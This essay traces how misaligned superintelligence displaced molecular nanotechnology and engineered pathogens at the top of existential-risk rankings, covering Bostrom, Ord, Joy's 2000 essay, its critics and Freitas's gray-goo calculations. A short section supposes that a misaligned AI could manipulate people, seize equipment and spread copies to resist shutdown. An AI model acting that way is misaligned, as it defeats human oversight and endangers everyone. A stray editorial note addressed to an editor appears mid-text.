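# How superintelligence displaced nanotechnology and engineered pathogens as the leading existential risk

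## What it means for one existential risk to lead the list

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since the 1990s a small community of futurists, philosophers and, later, donors has tried to work out which of these risks is the largest, and its answer has changed. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of probability, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Eighteen years later, in *The Precipice*, another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, put misaligned AI first, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Ord gave it a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). By then the community rarely discussed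 nanotechnology.

### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom counted a risk as existential if it would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk is narrower and covers only outcomes in which no humans survive. Global catastrophic risk is wider and covers death or damage on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. In their edited essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) include past wars and plagues in this category. Their rough threshold is ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, according to a review of the book by the risk researcher Seth Baum (2009).

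A plague that killed 90 percent of a world population of eight billion would cause 7.2 billion deaths, about 700 times the threshold for a global catastrophe. Some 800 million people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in 1750, so humanity would not be extinct. The plague would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuilt. Bostrom thought they might fail to, because earlier generations may have used up too much of the coal, oil and ore that a primitive society could reach. A society stuck permanently below today's level of technology would count as an existential disaster even though humans still existed.

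Some invented numbers show how this can reorder a list. Suppose that over the next century such a plague has a 5 percent chance of happening, and that the survivors fail to recover in one case out of twenty. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance of a misaligned AI that leaves no one alive. As a global catastrophe the plague is five times as likely. As an existential catastrophe it contributes 0.25 percent against the AI's 1 percent, so the order flips. (An AI that left people alive but permanently took the future out of their hands would add to existential risk and add nothing to extinction risk.)

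The 2002 and 2020 rankings differ in a similar way, so they are not fully comparable. Bostrom's list covered extinction by sudden disaster. He gave no percentages and offered the order more as a starting point for discussion than as a firm claim. Flawed superintelligence also appears in one of his separate lists of futures in which intelligent life continues but realises little of its potential, and he never combined the two entries. Ord instead ranked risks by their chance of causing an existential catastrophe of any kind within a century. Some of AI's rise between the two lists could therefore come from this change in what was counted, though that wouldn't explain why nanotechnology nearly vanished. Ord's figures are also rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that readers should not take them as "completely objective" and that they only show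 the right order of magnitude.

### Why the last ten percent matters so much

Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, tend to see an enormous gap between a plague that kills 90 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone, though many people would call the two nearly as bad. A central argument for the longtermist view comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, the region could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so if a life lasts roughly a century, each second of delay in settling those stars loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. The loss is greater if the people are computer simulations. Bostrom assumes that a star could power 10⁴² operations per second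 and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, which yields 10³⁸ lives per century, or about 10²⁹ per second.

So far this looks like a case for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concluded that safety should come first, because a delay loses only a slice of the future and extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 percent of a billion years is ten million years. That fits his claim that, for someone who wants to maximise the expected number of worthwhile lives, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. (Later writers often use his title for the loss that extinction would bring. He meant the cost of delay, as a reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* points out.)

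The argument assumes that it is a loss if possible people never come to exist, a premise many people reject. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, if nobody alive today will live to enjoy the settled universe, sudden extinction deprives each of the six billion people of 2003 of about 40 years of life. He put that loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. The plague that kills 90 percent of people is then about nine tenths as bad as extinction, whereas on the total view it is a vanishingly small fraction as bad if the survivors recover. Bostrom added that if some people alive today might live long enough to share in the settlement of space, the person-affecting stakes become huge again, but then the speed of progress matters as well as its safety.

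Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a critical history of the study of existential risk, say that most philosophers reject the impersonal way of counting that this kind of reasoning depends on. They add that if the reasoning values tiny reductions in risk above saving huge numbers of living people, a sceptic can conclude that the method may be wrong.

Someone who accepts the astronomical-waste argument will rank a disaster lower if survivors would reliably rebuild, however many people it kills. This probably lowers the ranking of pandemics more than that of runaway nanomachines or AI, though the argument doesn't single out any technology.

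### The three technologies

In these rankings, "nanotechnology" means molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with programmable machines, rather than the fine particles in sunscreen. The engineer K. Eric Drexler laid out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). Bostrom described the key device, an assembler, as a machine that could build a wide range of structures to atomic precision, given a detailed design, chemicals and energy. No one had built one. The fear was that someone would use the technology to make replicators, machines about the size of a bacterium that could feed on organic matter and copy themselves. A malicious person might release them deliberately, which is the danger Bostrom put first. He ranked accidental escape lower. In that scenario, nicknamed "gray goo", the replicators would consume the biosphere to copy themselves.

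Engineered pathogens, disease agents that people have deliberately altered or built, required no such engineering advance. Viruses and bacteria already copy themselves, and biologists already knew how to change them. Bostrom's example was an Australian experiment with mousepox, a disease of mice. The researchers were trying to make a virus that would sterilize mice for pest control, and accidentally produced one that killed 100 percent of the mice it infected. Even half of the vaccinated mice died. The virus was harmless to humans, but Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and he noted that the team had quickly published its work. He most feared a virus that would spread unnoticed for a long time before it killed.

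A superintelligence is an artificial intellect far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Bostrom worried that its makers, even without meaning harm, might give it the wrong goal, and that its intellectual advantage might give it the power to pursue that goal even if doing so harmed everyone. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person in the process.

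In 2002, the dangerous form of nanotechnology was a design on paper, engineered pathogens had a working precedent in mice, and superintelligence was a conjecture about where computer science might lead. None of the three had killed a large number of people, so any ranking had to rest mostly on argument.

### Three senses of "leading"

A risk can lead because people consider it the most probable, because it gets the most money and researchers, or because it gets the most public attention. The same risk can rank differently on each measure, as examples in *Existential Risks* show. Bostrom rated nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction, yet he wrote that it was already a well-recognised priority with a vast literature, and that he had nothing to add. He thought the risk from asteroids very small, but he still favoured more money for tracking them because that could reduce the risk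 fairly cheaply.

Bostrom suspected that films and novels distort people's sense of which disasters are plausible, because writers choose the ones that make good stories. A war against robots has heroes and a plot, but humanity dying out without warning, with nothing to replace it, has neither, so few people see it portrayed. If he was right, a danger could attract more public attention without becoming more likely, and an obscure danger could belong near the top of the list.

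The difference between how probable a risk is and how much money it attracts matters most after 2010, when effective altruists began to steer funds and careers into the field. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. According to Beard and Torres, effective altruists usually choose a cause by judging how important the problem is, how tractable it is (how far extra effort would help), and how neglected it is (how little money and work it already receives). They take neglectedness as a sign of how much an extra dollar can do. Beard and Torres write that many effective altruists put AI safety first because it did well on tractability and neglectedness, and did not necessarily think AI was the most probable cause of a global catastrophe.

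If that is right, AI could have taken first place in budgets without anyone revising their probability estimates. Budgets may also affect those estimates. A field that hires mostly AI researchers will probably survey mostly people who worry about AI, and its average estimate of the risk will rise. So a new grant programme is weak evidence that opinions about probability have changed, and a higher estimate is weak evidence of new arguments.

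### Whose list it was

Beard and Torres trace the community back to the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits and who found one another in the late 1980s and the 1990s with the help of the early internet. The transhumanists overlapped with futurists who were excited about nanotechnology. Bostrom presented an early version of his 2002 paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit devoted to Drexler's ideas, so his first audience already took molecular manufacturing seriously. He also thanked several nanotechnology writers for their comments.

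In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which gave the subject an academic home. The effective altruism movement came next, growing after 2009 around Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded and whose members give a large share of their income to effective charities. The movement began with global poverty and later took up the far future. Beard and Torres, whose history ends in 2020, judge that by then a large portion of existential-risk scholars, maybe a significant majority, had become effective altruists. Many people passed through more than one of these groups, so it makes sense to speak of one community with a changing membership.

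Governments and the public never shared the existential risk community's ranking during these two decades. Since 1945, scientists who warned the public about threats to human survival had mostly talked about nuclear weapons and, from the 1960s, increasingly about pollution, population and resources. Beard and Torres argue that outsiders had little reason to adopt the community's priorities, because few of them shared its founders' hopes for a posthuman civilisation spread across the galaxy. When AI replaced nanotechnology at the top of the community's list, a few hundred or at most a few thousand people had changed their minds, or new people had joined them.

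Within this community, AI took first place from nanotechnology. Engineered pathogens had never led its researchers' lists of extinction risks. In 2002 Bostrom ranked them fifth, one place below badly programmed superintelligence. By 2020 they had risen to second in Ord's estimates, with about three percentage points of risk to AI's ten, according to a summary by Fodor (2020), a critic of Ord's book.

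The best evidence against this correction comes from readers rather than researchers. In 2011, 1,090 people answered a survey on LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started. *2011 Survey Results* lists an engineered pandemic first with 17.8 percent of the votes, ahead of "unfriendly" (misaligned) AI with 16.5 percent, while nanotechnology got 4.2 percent. The pandemic's lead grew the following year. But the question asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, and a plague can do that without causing extinction. One forum member analysed 822 of the responses and found that people with stronger ties to LessWrong were more likely to name AI, judging by their standing there, their time on the site and how much of its core reading they had done. A single survey can't show whether the reading persuaded them or whether people who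 already worried about AI were the ones who stayed.

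## Bill Joy's 2000 essay on three self-replicating technologies

In April 2000, two years before Bostrom published his ranking, *Wired* introduced the same three technologies to a much larger public in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Its author was Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could end the human species, and he wanted people to give up some of the research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) pointed out in *Promise and Peril* that the warnings were not entirely new, but Joy was hard to dismiss as an opponent of technology because he had helped to create the Java programming language.

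*Wired* gave about ten pages of its July issue to responses from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post on a transhumanist mailing list whose members had already harshly criticised the essay, expresses disappointment that most of the responses were favourable. Joy seems to have had more support among the magazine's readers than in the community that later ranked these risks.

### The argument

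Joy's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics share a dangerous feature: their products could copy themselves.
- Building them takes knowledge, and doesn't take rare materials or large plants.
- Individuals and small groups could therefore cause destruction on a scale that once required a state.
- So people should relinquish some of this research, which means giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

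Because a replicator copies itself, a small effort can cause great harm. A single escaped replicator that doubled every hour would pass a billion copies in 30 hours. The second premise distinguishes the three technologies from nuclear weapons, since a government can guard plutonium much more easily than an idea. Two of Joy's critics, Brown and Duguid (2001), quote his fear of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" in *Don't Count Society Out*. They thought that accidents worried him even more than malice did.

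The argument also needs a premise about how much damage each copy does. A computer virus copies itself, and anyone with a laptop and some skill can write one, yet it doesn't threaten human survival. Mass destruction also falls short of extinction. Brown and Duguid compared the distance between the threats of 2001 and the end of society to the distance between one million and infinity.

### Where each fear came from

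Joy relied on Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for what he wrote about robots. Kurzweil accepted some responsibility, writing that he had "played a role in bringing these dangers to Bill's attention". Joy also quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on whether humans would keep control of their machines. Some of the press pounced on that quotation, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*.

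Joy warned that people might come to depend on AI so heavily that they lost control of it, that robots might outcompete people, and that a robot species might replace humanity. He thought the last could follow quickly, because once an intelligent robot existed it would be "only a small step to a robot species".

None of this involves a machine that pursues a badly specified goal, like Bostrom's solar-system calculator. Kurzweil came a little closer when he summarised Joy's worry as whether such robots would stay "reliably friendly" to humans, but he didn't explain why they might not. Without such an explanation, Joy's version gave people a reason to stop AI research but little idea of what safety research would look like. If the danger is that a superior species will displace an inferior one, the obvious response is to avoid creating the superior species. Researchers who think the danger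 is a wrong goal can also try to work out how to specify the right one.

Joy's discussion of nanotechnology drew on Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and a 1999 conversation about molecular electronics, the attempt to build circuits with single molecules as transistors and wires. Laboratories had recently shown that individual molecules could conduct and switch current and store information. Joy expected the electronics industry to move to such circuits within the decade and assemblers to follow, which he thought could, at worst, lead to gray goo.

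Molecular circuits are weak evidence that assemblers are possible. A molecule that switches a current is a component that someone still has to make by chemistry and put in place. It is little evidence that a programmable machine could place atoms one at a time, and even less that such a machine could build another like itself. Molecular electronics also supported Joy's fear of robots, because he expected it to keep computers improving at the pace of Moore's law for another 30 years.

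Joy's fear of an engineered plague, the danger with the firmest physical basis, came from a novel, Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*. The mousepox experiment that Bostrom later cited became public in 2001, the year after Joy's essay. Joy learned of all three dangers mainly from books and from people he knew, and no experiment had shown that a catastrophe was developing.

### His dates, and the odds of extinction

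Joy thought assemblers were likely within 20 years, or by about 2020. Kurzweil was more cautious, and put self-replicating nanomachines at least one decade and probably more than two decades away. Nobody has yet built an assembler. Molecular electronics didn't take over within the decade either. *Whence Molecular Electronics?* (2004) conceded that some claims in the field may have been exaggerated, but considered it premature to speak of a crisis. Silicon was still the semiconductor industry's dominant material when Choi and Mody described attempts to displace it in *The long history of molecular electronics* (2009).

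Joy's other date, 2030 for the possible arrival of intelligent robots, is still ahead. Several critics thought it absurd. Davies, a *Wired* reader, objected in *Letters to the Editor* that much AI research didn't even tax the computers of 2000, and that the bottleneck was understanding intelligence. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos wrote that faster chips don't necessarily get smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication". Kurzweil (2001) called this view shortsighted in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Brown and Duguid judged that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's learning ability, language or common sense.

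These objections have held up less well than Joy's date. Machines now hold fluent conversations and write software, abilities they learned from enormous amounts of data on much faster hardware. Davies was right that speed alone would not be enough, because the methods also had to improve. But today's systems are mostly programs in data centres, and there is no sign of the robot species that Joy thought would be a small step away.

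The capability arrived sooner in genetics, but it was less accessible than Joy feared. According to Kurzweil, Joy thought college laboratories would soon be able to make designer pathogens. Five years after the essay, American government and university scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people, after a decade of difficult research. Their work is strong evidence that people can build a deadly virus from knowledge of its genes, but much weaker evidence that a student could do so.

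Joy's essay also brought in the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie had used to estimate the odds of human extinction. *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996) starts with a risk of about 5 percent over the next five centuries, a guess based on nuclear war, disease, pollution and other dangers, and then raises it to 40 percent. Roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so our place in human history would be ordinary if humanity ended soon. If humanity went on to settle the galaxy, we would belong to a tiny group of early humans, perhaps fewer than one in ten million. Leslie thought we should be reluctant to believe that we are so exceptional, and should therefore give more weight to an early end.

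Leslie was a little more hopeful in his book, putting the chance of surviving the five centuries at perhaps 70 percent. Spread evenly, a 30 percent risk over 500 years comes to about 7 percent per century, and a 40 percent risk to about 10 percent. The engineer Ronald Bracewell complained in his review of the book, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), that Leslie never combined his separate risks mathematically and merely reported what he felt "inclined to say".

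The odds can't be used to rank the three technologies, because most of the increase from 5 to 40 percent came from an argument about birth order that applies equally to every cause of extinction. But four years before Joy grouped the technologies together, Leslie had put computers ahead of nanotechnology. He thought gray goo was probably two or three centuries away and that ordinary, full-sized computers were the main threat in the near future. They helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems that might break down catastrophically, and some AI researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced people entirely.

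### Kurzweil's reply: relinquish less, defend more

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed about the remedy. He argued that nanotechnology results from every branch of industry making things smaller, so there is no single programme for a government to cancel. He also argued that the same research produces both the benefits and the risks, so a ban on bioengineering would block cancer treatments along with engineered pathogens. He quoted Kaczynski in support of this point, while rejecting Kaczynski's conclusion. Any country or company that gave up such fields, he said, would commit "economic suicide".

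His most important objection was that if responsible scientists abandoned a broad field, the work would continue underground, where terrorists and other reckless people would have a monopoly on the expertise. This is plausible for pathogens, which a small group can work on in secret, but less convincing for a technology that still needs decades of open, expensive research before anyone can misuse it. A ban on assemblers in 2000 might well have kept them from terrorists, because no terrorist could have invented one.

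Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment in place of Joy's broad kind. The Foresight Institute had suggested that nanotechnologists refuse to build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist, had a related design called the broadcast architecture, in which machines fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a central server instead of carrying them. If the machines began copying themselves out of control, the operators could stop sending the instructions. Kurzweil noted that this safeguard is impossible in biology, because every cell carries its own genetic code. He thought nanotechnology could be made safer than biotechnology in that respect, though nanomachines might also be stronger and more intelligent than any organism.

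He told *Wired* that narrow relinquishment by itself would only buy time to develop defences, an approach that later writers called differential technological development. The novelist Vernor Vinge liked the idea but warned about bans that can be enforced only with the banned technology. Joy wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons. The Register criticised this as impractical, and some technology enthusiasts complained that Joy had ignored the danger of monitoring everyone and the harm that slower growth would do to the poor.

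Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. When they first appeared, people feared they would destroy computer networks. Defenders kept up, and he estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill people by arguing that this makes them a harder test, because more people are willing to release them and society takes the problem less seriously.

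I think that answer, taken on its own terms, would be only half right.

Defenders of a network can recover from many successful attacks, because they can restore damaged computers from backups and send out a repair within hours. A vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute, and the people who die in the meantime can't be brought back.

Joy and Kurzweil later compromised. In October 2005, after American officials put the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in a public database, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the decision "extremely foolish" in *A recipe for destruction*. They repeated Joy's premise that a virus, unlike an atomic bomb, needs no rare raw materials. They asked scientific organisations to limit such publications and called for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Their proposal combined relinquishment of one kind of publication with the defences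 Kurzweil had wanted, and it covered only pathogens.

### Brown and Duguid's reply: the forecasts leave out society

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued that he saw a technology coming but missed the governments, courts, markets and protesters that would get in its way. Their main precedent was nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household uranium supplies and family nuclear rockets, and as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The actual number was around 100. Engineering problems, cost, regulation and public opposition had slowed the technology.

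They saw the same thing happening to genetically modified food. It had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but then Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds and consumers organised boycotts. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up where it wasn't allowed.

These cases show that society can slow a product that needs customers and permits, but a person who wants to release a plague needs neither. The nuclear example is also mixed evidence, because the superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons during the decades when protesters and regulators held back nuclear power stations.

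Brown and Duguid's second argument was that nothing replicates itself in isolation. A replicator needs materials, energy and suitable surroundings, so people can limit it by controlling its environment, as they did with disease through sanitation and health codes. Artificial replicators would be especially fragile at first. Merkle pointed out that they work only in carefully controlled artificial settings, and that even this is difficult. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently also destroys its own means of spreading.

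The argument is strong against early nanomachines but weaker against pathogens, because the human body is already a suitable environment for them. Leslie mentions that when myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every 1,000 infected rabbits. A disease can therefore be extremely lethal and still spread widely before it runs out of hosts. The rabbits survived as a species, which supports Brown and Duguid on extinction, but a similar death rate in humans would still be catastrophic.

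Brown and Duguid also warned against overreacting. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Malthus calculated that population could grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only nine-fold. Population grew about six-fold and food kept pace, but his reasoning had by then helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. They feared that exaggerated technological threats might similarly make civil liberties look like a luxury. They still wanted new institutions, and thought warnings like Joy's could help prevent the predicted disasters.

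### Does self-replication explain the danger of AI?

Pathogens are dangerous mostly because they self-replicate. A single virus particle is tiny, cannot plan, and becomes a threat only by multiplying. The same is true of gray goo. If either lost the ability to copy itself, the danger would shrink to roughly the harm the original release could do.

AI is different because its danger depends mainly on what the system can do and what it is trying to achieve. Kurzweil could reasonably cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without much intelligence, as a success story. But even a single superintelligence with a harmful goal could be dangerous, since it might manipulate people or take control of existing equipment. Software is also easy to duplicate, and copying would increase the danger because a system with many copies would be harder to shut down and could do more work at once.

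Brown and Duguid distinguished organisms and nanomachines, which might overrun humanity blindly, from intelligent robots, which might do so deliberately. Their argument about controlling the environment works only against the first group, because intelligent robots could look for ways around the controls. On robots, they mostly argued that such machines were a long way off. They cited a 2000 conference at MIT where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Their reply to this part of Joy's essay depends largely on that forecast being right.

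Joy's second premise also fits AI badly. Training the most capable systems takes large data centres and many specialised chips, so it resembles the nuclear industry more than a plague made in a college laboratory. The premise fits better once a system exists, because anyone who obtains a copy can run it with far less equipment than training required. A government that wanted to restrict AI could therefore start with the chips and data centres, an option that Joy's picture of knowledge-based destruction leaves out.

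Grouping the three technologies helped Joy show that a small release of something that copies itself can do unlimited harm. But it also made the three look equally urgent and equally suited to one remedy. Pathogens already existed and required vaccines and care in publishing research, while assemblers might never be built. The most important question about AI was what goals the machines would have, and people had no reason to ask it if they thought of the danger in terms of self-replication.

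---

This note is for the editor and not for print. I did not use S1, the copy of Joy's essay, because I saw no confirmation from you that I could. According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked the *Wired* original as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and left its use for you to confirm. I based the account of Joy's argument on your brief, the replies and The Register's summary, so it gives Leslie's own figures in place of the extinction odds Joy himself cites.

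Could you also delete the sentence beginning "I think that answer" in the passage on computer viruses? It breaks the third-person rule, and the paragraph makes sense without it.

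## Gray goo and why nanotechnologists stopped ranking it first

Gray goo, an idea Joy took from Drexler, was the oldest and best-known fear about nanotechnology. By 2004, Drexler and several people who worked on his ideas had decided that an accident with runaway machines was unlikely and wanted more attention on what people might do with the technology on purpose. They reached this view partly by working out what a runaway machine would need and partly by designing a kind of factory that made such machines unnecessary.

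### Drexler's replicator

The assembler in *Engines of Creation* is a microscopic, computer-controlled robot arm that brings reactive molecules together in a set order. Drexler's evidence that this could work was the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells from genetic instructions. To copy itself, an assembler would also have to carry instructions for all its parts, including its computer.

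In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler also estimated how long copying would take, and Merkle and a fellow nanotechnologist, Robert Freitas, reprinted the estimate in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Drexler calculated that the parts would contain under 150 million atoms, about 100 million of them in the computer, and rounded up to a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms per second, one copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as fast as some bacteria reproduce.

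Suppose one of these machines floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals and builds a copy of itself every 1,000 seconds. The copies build too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are 2³⁶ machines, about 69 billion, whereas the original working alone would have built only 36 copies. If each machine contains a billion carbon atoms, it weighs roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and all of them together weigh only about a milligram. If the doubling continued for another 20 hours, they would weigh as much as all life on Earth.

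Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He added that the machines need not be gray or gooey, and that the name was meant to suggest that something able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than crabgrass. He concluded that humanity could not risk "certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

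The bottle makes exponential growth look easier than it would be outdoors. It holds prepared molecules that supply both material and energy, every machine can reach them, and the heat from the reactions can escape. An escaped replicator would have to find usable material and break it down, and machines in the middle of a swarm would soon run out. If only the machines at the edge can keep copying themselves, the population grows much more slowly than by repeated doubling.

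### Freitas's numbers

Soon after Joy's essay appeared, Freitas (2000), then at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to quantify these limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. ("Ecophagy" means eating the ecosystem.) He estimated that the simplest self-contained assembler would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. If nothing else limited them, its descendants could convert the biosphere in around two hours.

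Food and energy turned out to be weak limits on self-replicating machines. Rock contains too little usable energy to run them, but living matter supplies both carbon and fuel. On an average patch of land, it holds about ten times the energy that a full day of sunshine delivers. Some ingredients would be scarce. The designs of the time used far more sulfur than organisms contain, which might slow copying by a factor of up to 41, but the number of machines would still double in little more than an hour.

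Distance is a more important limit. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to spread around the world from a single laboratory. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance would slow the spread from an accident but do little against a well-prepared attack.

The most important limit is heat. Using a figure from Drexler's *Nanosystems*, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would give off about 100 megajoules. A small population could double every 100 seconds without noticeably affecting the climate, but a large one would warm the planet. To stay below a given temperature, each doubling would then have to take about twice as long as the one before. In one of his examples, the machines keep the average surface temperature at 27°C. They reach the heat limit after converting 0.001 percent of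 the biosphere, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months.

Replicators that added only about 4°C of warming, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months. (That figure seems to cover only the final doubling. By his own rule, the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long, so it should be more than three years. The correction favours the defenders.)

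The heat limit alone wouldn't save anyone, because if the machines could work at the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days and the heat would kill most living things before the machines reached them. Freitas claimed that fast replicators would be easy to detect and slow ones would leave time to respond. Very slow replicators might escape thermal monitoring, but they would take many years. Plants might also grow back faster than the machines could consume them, unless the machines removed somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass a year.

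All of this assumes somebody is watching and has a defence ready. Freitas thought the danger was real, and he wanted satellites to monitor the whole surface of the Earth in infrared, a research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life as nonbiological hardware that could forage for itself.

His "gray dust" scenario leaves much less time. The replicators float in the air, take carbon from it and run on sunlight. After 1.85 days they block 1 percent of the light they could eventually block, and after two days they block all of it. The instruments of 2000 would detect them only about three and a half hours before the sky darkened, though more sensitive dust monitors could give an earlier warning. Freitas proposed a defensive fleet of nanorobots carrying fine nets, launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites around the world. Defenders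 would have to build and station the fleet beforehand, using molecular manufacturing about as advanced as the attacker's.

Freitas called deliberate attacks "more difficult scenarios". An attacker could let the machines multiply quietly, then switch them all at once from copying to killing. Freitas imagined catching them in time with about 10²¹ monitoring robots that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. He calculated that the robots would take up only about 1,000 cubic metres in total and use about 0.1 percent of the power humanity generates. The calculation does not show that any government could build such a system, or that people would accept machines inspecting their cells.

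Freitas's paper made the discussion more quantitative. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked him for "hard numbers" but had several concerns about the analysis. Another post in the same discussion, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objects that the paper would not establish a safe path to nanotechnology even if every detail were right. It argues that long before anyone could turn the biosphere to dust, countries would use molecular manufacturing to build better fighter jets and then huge numbers of nuclear weapons.

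### Designing out the accident

Nanotechnologists had already begun to write safety rules. In February 1999, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, that included Drexler and Merkle. Freitas later reviewed the draft critically, and Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The resulting 2000 version has a firm rule against replicators that can copy themselves in nature.

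Several of the proposed safeguards would make escape useless to the machine:

- It depends on a single artificial fuel, or on artificial "vitamins" that do not exist anywhere in nature. (Dependence on something merely rare would be weaker, because an escaped machine might still find some.)
- It needs a broadcast signal to copy itself, as in Merkle's design.
- It has a built-in termination date.

Another worry was that replicators might evolve around these restrictions. Organisms evolve because a small copying error sometimes produces a slightly different organism that still works. The guidelines therefore recommend encrypting any blueprint that a replicator carries, so that a single error turns the whole blueprint into nonsense when the machine decodes it. A faulty copy would then fail instead of becoming a new variety. The guidelines are less strict about evolution than about free-living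 replication. They only "discourage" evolution within a manufacturing system, and they discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories.

The model was the American government's guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which privately funded scientists had largely followed voluntarily. That is a reasonable precedent for careful researchers, but it gives much less protection against someone who wants a replicator to escape, since that person can leave the safeguards out. The workshop participants pointed out that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01 percent, and as a group they endorsed no treaty.

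In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), went further in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't require a free-roaming replicator. According to the paper's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler now held that such manufacturing could be entirely non-biological and "inherently safe".

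Their alternative resembles a tiny factory, in which machines sit in fixed positions and pass parts along, as conveyor belts and assembly robots do. No single machine has to feed itself, move around outdoors or carry a full set of plans. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* compares the machines to a light bulb, which does nothing once it is out of its socket.

Such a factory can still make the parts for another factory, so production can grow by doubling, but it cannot do this alone in the wild. Phoenix listed what a goo machine would have to fit into a very small body: a fabricator, a system for gathering and digesting food, a computer with complete blueprints, and a shell that could cope with the environment. In The Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo*, he concludes that a nanofactory could not mutate into goo by accident and that "if gray goo happens,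 it will be deliberate".

I find no good reply to this argument about accidents, provided that manufacturers do choose factories. A free-living replicator would be harder to build and worse at making products, so they would have little reason to prefer it. But Drexler and Phoenix had shown only that goo was unnecessary, not that it was impossible. People have written many computer viruses with no practical purpose, and Phoenix himself thought someone would probably try to make goo eventually.

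### The arms race that remained

A country with factories that copy themselves could multiply its arsenal very quickly, even if nothing escaped from them. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, Phoenix gives the example of a factory that copies itself in a day and so becomes a billion factories in a month.

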